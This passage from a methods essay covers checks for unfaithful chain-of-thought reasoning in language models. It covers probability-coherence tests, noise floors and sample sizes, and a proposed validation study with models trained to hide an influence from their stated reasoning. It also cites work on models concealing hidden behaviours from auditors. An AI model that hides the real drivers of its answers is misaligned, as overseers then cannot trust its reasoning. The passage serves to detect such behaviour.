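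To find out what detectors add beyond that, Angdembay and colleagues tested them separately on right and wrong answers. They measured how often a detector ranked a random unfaithful chain above a random faithful one, where guessing scores 0.5. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. The automatic measures that didn't use a judge had some success on right answers but no detectable success on wrong ones. Anyone testing a coherence check should split the results the same way.

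Their results also count against using step removal as a substitute for human labels. This method treats an answer as faithful if it changes when part of the reasoning is removed. It scored 0.35 against the experts' labels, which is worse than random guessing. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can easily rederive a missing step, whereas an argument built around a fixed answer may be harder to repair.

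### Designing the check

A better test starts from a specific suspicion. For the central bank, we might suspect that something makes the model overstate the chance of a cut whenever the question asks about one. The tester would then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the suspected influence and which answers it should push up or down, before collecting any answers.
2. Use a pilot run to choose questions whose probabilities are well away from 0 and 1.
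3. Add linked questions that respond differently to the biases we already know about.
4. Ask every question in a separate session, with the same role and instructions, and have the model reason before it gives a number.
5. Use several wordings of each question and repeat each wording, to estimate the noise floor.
6. Ask equivalent questions on unrelated topics, to measure the model's usual residuals.
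7. Flag a case only if its residual exceeds both the noise floor and the model's usual residual, in the predicted direction.

The second step matters because nearly certain answers are almost automatically coherent. Potash used only items whose probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9. The hidden fact also had to change the event's probability by at least 0.10 to 0.15. If a cut were equally likely after a weak or a strong jobs report, the law of total probability would hold whatever chance the model gave to a weak report.

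For the third step, suppose the model believes that the bank will cut with probability 0.5, hold with probability 0.3 and raise rates with probability 0.2. We ask about each outcome and its negation. Four possible distortions would then produce these sums:

| What distorts the answers | Cut + no cut | Hold + no hold | Cut + hold + raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pull toward 0.5 (d = 0.1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
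| 0.1 added to every answer | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 added only when the question asks whether the bank will cut | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| A stronger belief in a cut, applied to every question | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If our suspicion is right, we should see the pattern in the third row, where only one of the two pairs is off. The first two rows describe ordinary biases, either of which could make the model fail a check that used a single rule. The last row matches the economist example, and taking more care in the other steps won't reveal that kind of influence.

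The noise floor depends on how the tester spreads the answers over wordings. Suppose repeated answers to one wording have a standard deviation of 0.06, and the averages for different wordings have a standard deviation of 0.03. With three wordings and five repeats of each, the variance of a question's average is 0.03²/3 + 0.06²/15 = 0.00054. The sum of the averages for a pair of questions has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is 0.033. For a perfectly coherent model, the sum would differ from 1 by more than 1.96 × 0.033 = 0.064 in about 5% of cases. Only half of those cases would count as flags, because the difference must be in the direction the tester predicted.

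Increasing the total from 15 answers to 60 lowers the threshold from 0.064 to 0.032 if the tester writes twelve wordings. If the tester keeps the same three wordings, the threshold falls only to 0.053, because extra repeats can't average out the effect of a wording.

Applying many checks also raises the chance of a false flag. If a tester applies ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false flag, a coherent model will fail at least one of them about 40% of the time. This is another reason to choose the important comparison in advance.

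### Following up a flag

A flag should lead to an experimental test, such as removing the suspected evidence from the prompt or forcing an answer before the reasoning. These tests need enough repeated answers per prompt. Sarfati and colleagues averaged three, but if single answers have a standard deviation of 0.066, it takes about 14 per prompt for a change of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, since the standard error of the difference is then 0.066 × √(2/14) ≈ 0.025.

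Suppose the follow-up flags 70% of unfaithful cases and 5% of faithful ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the coherence check. Of the 230 answers the coherence check flagged in the hypothetical example, the follow-up would also flag 35 of the 50 unfaithful ones and 9 of the 180 faithful ones. About 80% of the answers flagged by both tests (35 of 44) would then have unfaithful reasoning, but 65 of the 100 unfaithful cases would be missed.

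If the tester already suspects a particular article and can remove it, it may be simpler to skip the coherence check and compare the model's answers with and without that article. This direct test is easier to interpret and needs only 28 answers per case, while a coherence check that asks six linked questions in three wordings, with five repeats, needs 90. The coherence check is more attractive when a forecasting service has already collected the linked answers, when there are dozens of articles to consider, or when the influence comes from the model's training and so cannot be removed from the prompt.

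### A validation study

To measure sensitivity and specificity, researchers need cases in which they know what influenced the answer. They could create these cases by training models, as Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain the rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and the rest learned to cite facts that the rule did not use. However, the explanations came after the answer, so they were not chains of thought.

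A study of coherence checks could use invented central banks, each with ten facts such as its inflation rate, its country's unemployment and the age of its governor. The researchers would train three groups of models to reason and then state probabilities:

- *No added influence*: the probability of a cut depends on inflation and unemployment, and the reasoning mentions both.
- *Disclosed influence*: an older governor also adds 0.1 when the question asks about a cut, and the reasoning mentions the governor's age.
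- *Hidden influence*: the governor's age has the same effect, but the reasoning mentions only inflation and unemployment.

The disclosed group is the most important control. Its probabilities should be as incoherent as the hidden group's, so a check that uses only the numbers will flag both groups equally often. Such a check detects the influence, so to detect unfaithfulness the tester would also have to read the reasoning and see whether it mentions the governor's age. A few more models should have a hidden influence that also lowers the stated probability of no cut, to confirm that the check misses them.

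*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses an even closer match. It edits one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies answer "No" to the same question for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful for one copy is unfaithful for the other.

Training a model to hide an influence doesn't guarantee that the influence affects every answer. The researchers should change the governor's age in each case, average many answers, and keep the case only if the probability changes. They should also change an irrelevant fact in the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains why such a control matters for a method that tests a reasoning step by making the model unlearn it, because unlearning irrelevant or shuffled content can also affect the score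 substantially.

Single answers are a poor basis for these labels. Angdembay and colleagues collected problems that a model failed without a hint and solved with one. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them.

The training method matters as well. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours that the models don't admit to when asked. Auditors found the behaviour more easily in models trained on documents describing it than in models trained on demonstrations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) adjusted the training so that nearly all their models showed a given behaviour about equally often, usually within six percentage points. They still found large differences in how easily tools that read a model's activations could detect the behaviour. The results of a study that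 used a single training method might therefore mainly reflect that method.

### How many cases the study needs

For a rate p measured on n independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). To measure a sensitivity of 50% to within 5 percentage points, we need

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384,

or roughly 400 hidden-influence cases. A false-flag rate of 20% needs 246 for the same margin. By comparison, Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method for *Biases in the Blind Spot* on 40 biases that they had told a model to follow and conceal. It found 34 of them, which is 85% with a margin of about 11 points.

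The likelihood ratio is harder to pin down, because it depends on the less common outcome. With sensitivity s measured on n₁ cases and false-flag rate f on n₀ cases, the standard error of its logarithm is

√((1 − s)/(s × n₁) + (1 − f)/(f × n₀)).

If a check flagged 50% of 400 unfaithful cases and 20% of 400 faithful ones, the ratio of the two rates would be 2.5, with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 3.1. If it flagged only 5% of the faithful cases, the ratio would be 10, with an interval of about 6.5 to 15.5. A check with a lower false-flag rate therefore needs more faithful cases to estimate the ratio with the same relative precision.

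These calculations treat the cases as independent, but answers from the same model tend to succeed or fail together. When Angdembay and colleagues allowed for similarities within each model and subject, their interval for how well wrong answers predicted unfaithfulness became nearly twice as wide. Suppose each trained model answers 20 cases, and the correlation between cases from the same model is 0.1. Each group then needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many cases, or 1,160 instead of 400. That requires 58 models per group and 174 in all, far fewer than the 720 in *Pando*. At 90 answers per case, the 3,480 cases would take about 313,000 answers, slightly fewer than Andrews and Sarkar collected for their stock returns. Checking that the influence works in each case would require additional answers.

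With trained models, the researchers can choose how many unfaithful cases to include. If they used ordinary answers, of which perhaps 10% have unfaithful reasoning, they would have to label about 4,000 to find 400 unfaithful cases. But error rates measured on trained models may not carry over to ordinary ones. Angdembay and colleagues trained detectors on the activations of models told to justify a given answer. The detectors easily recognised other cases of this kind, but they didn't reliably identify the reasoning chains that experts had called unfaithful. Detectors trained on answers that a hint had changed sometimes did, so the study should include a set of those answers too.
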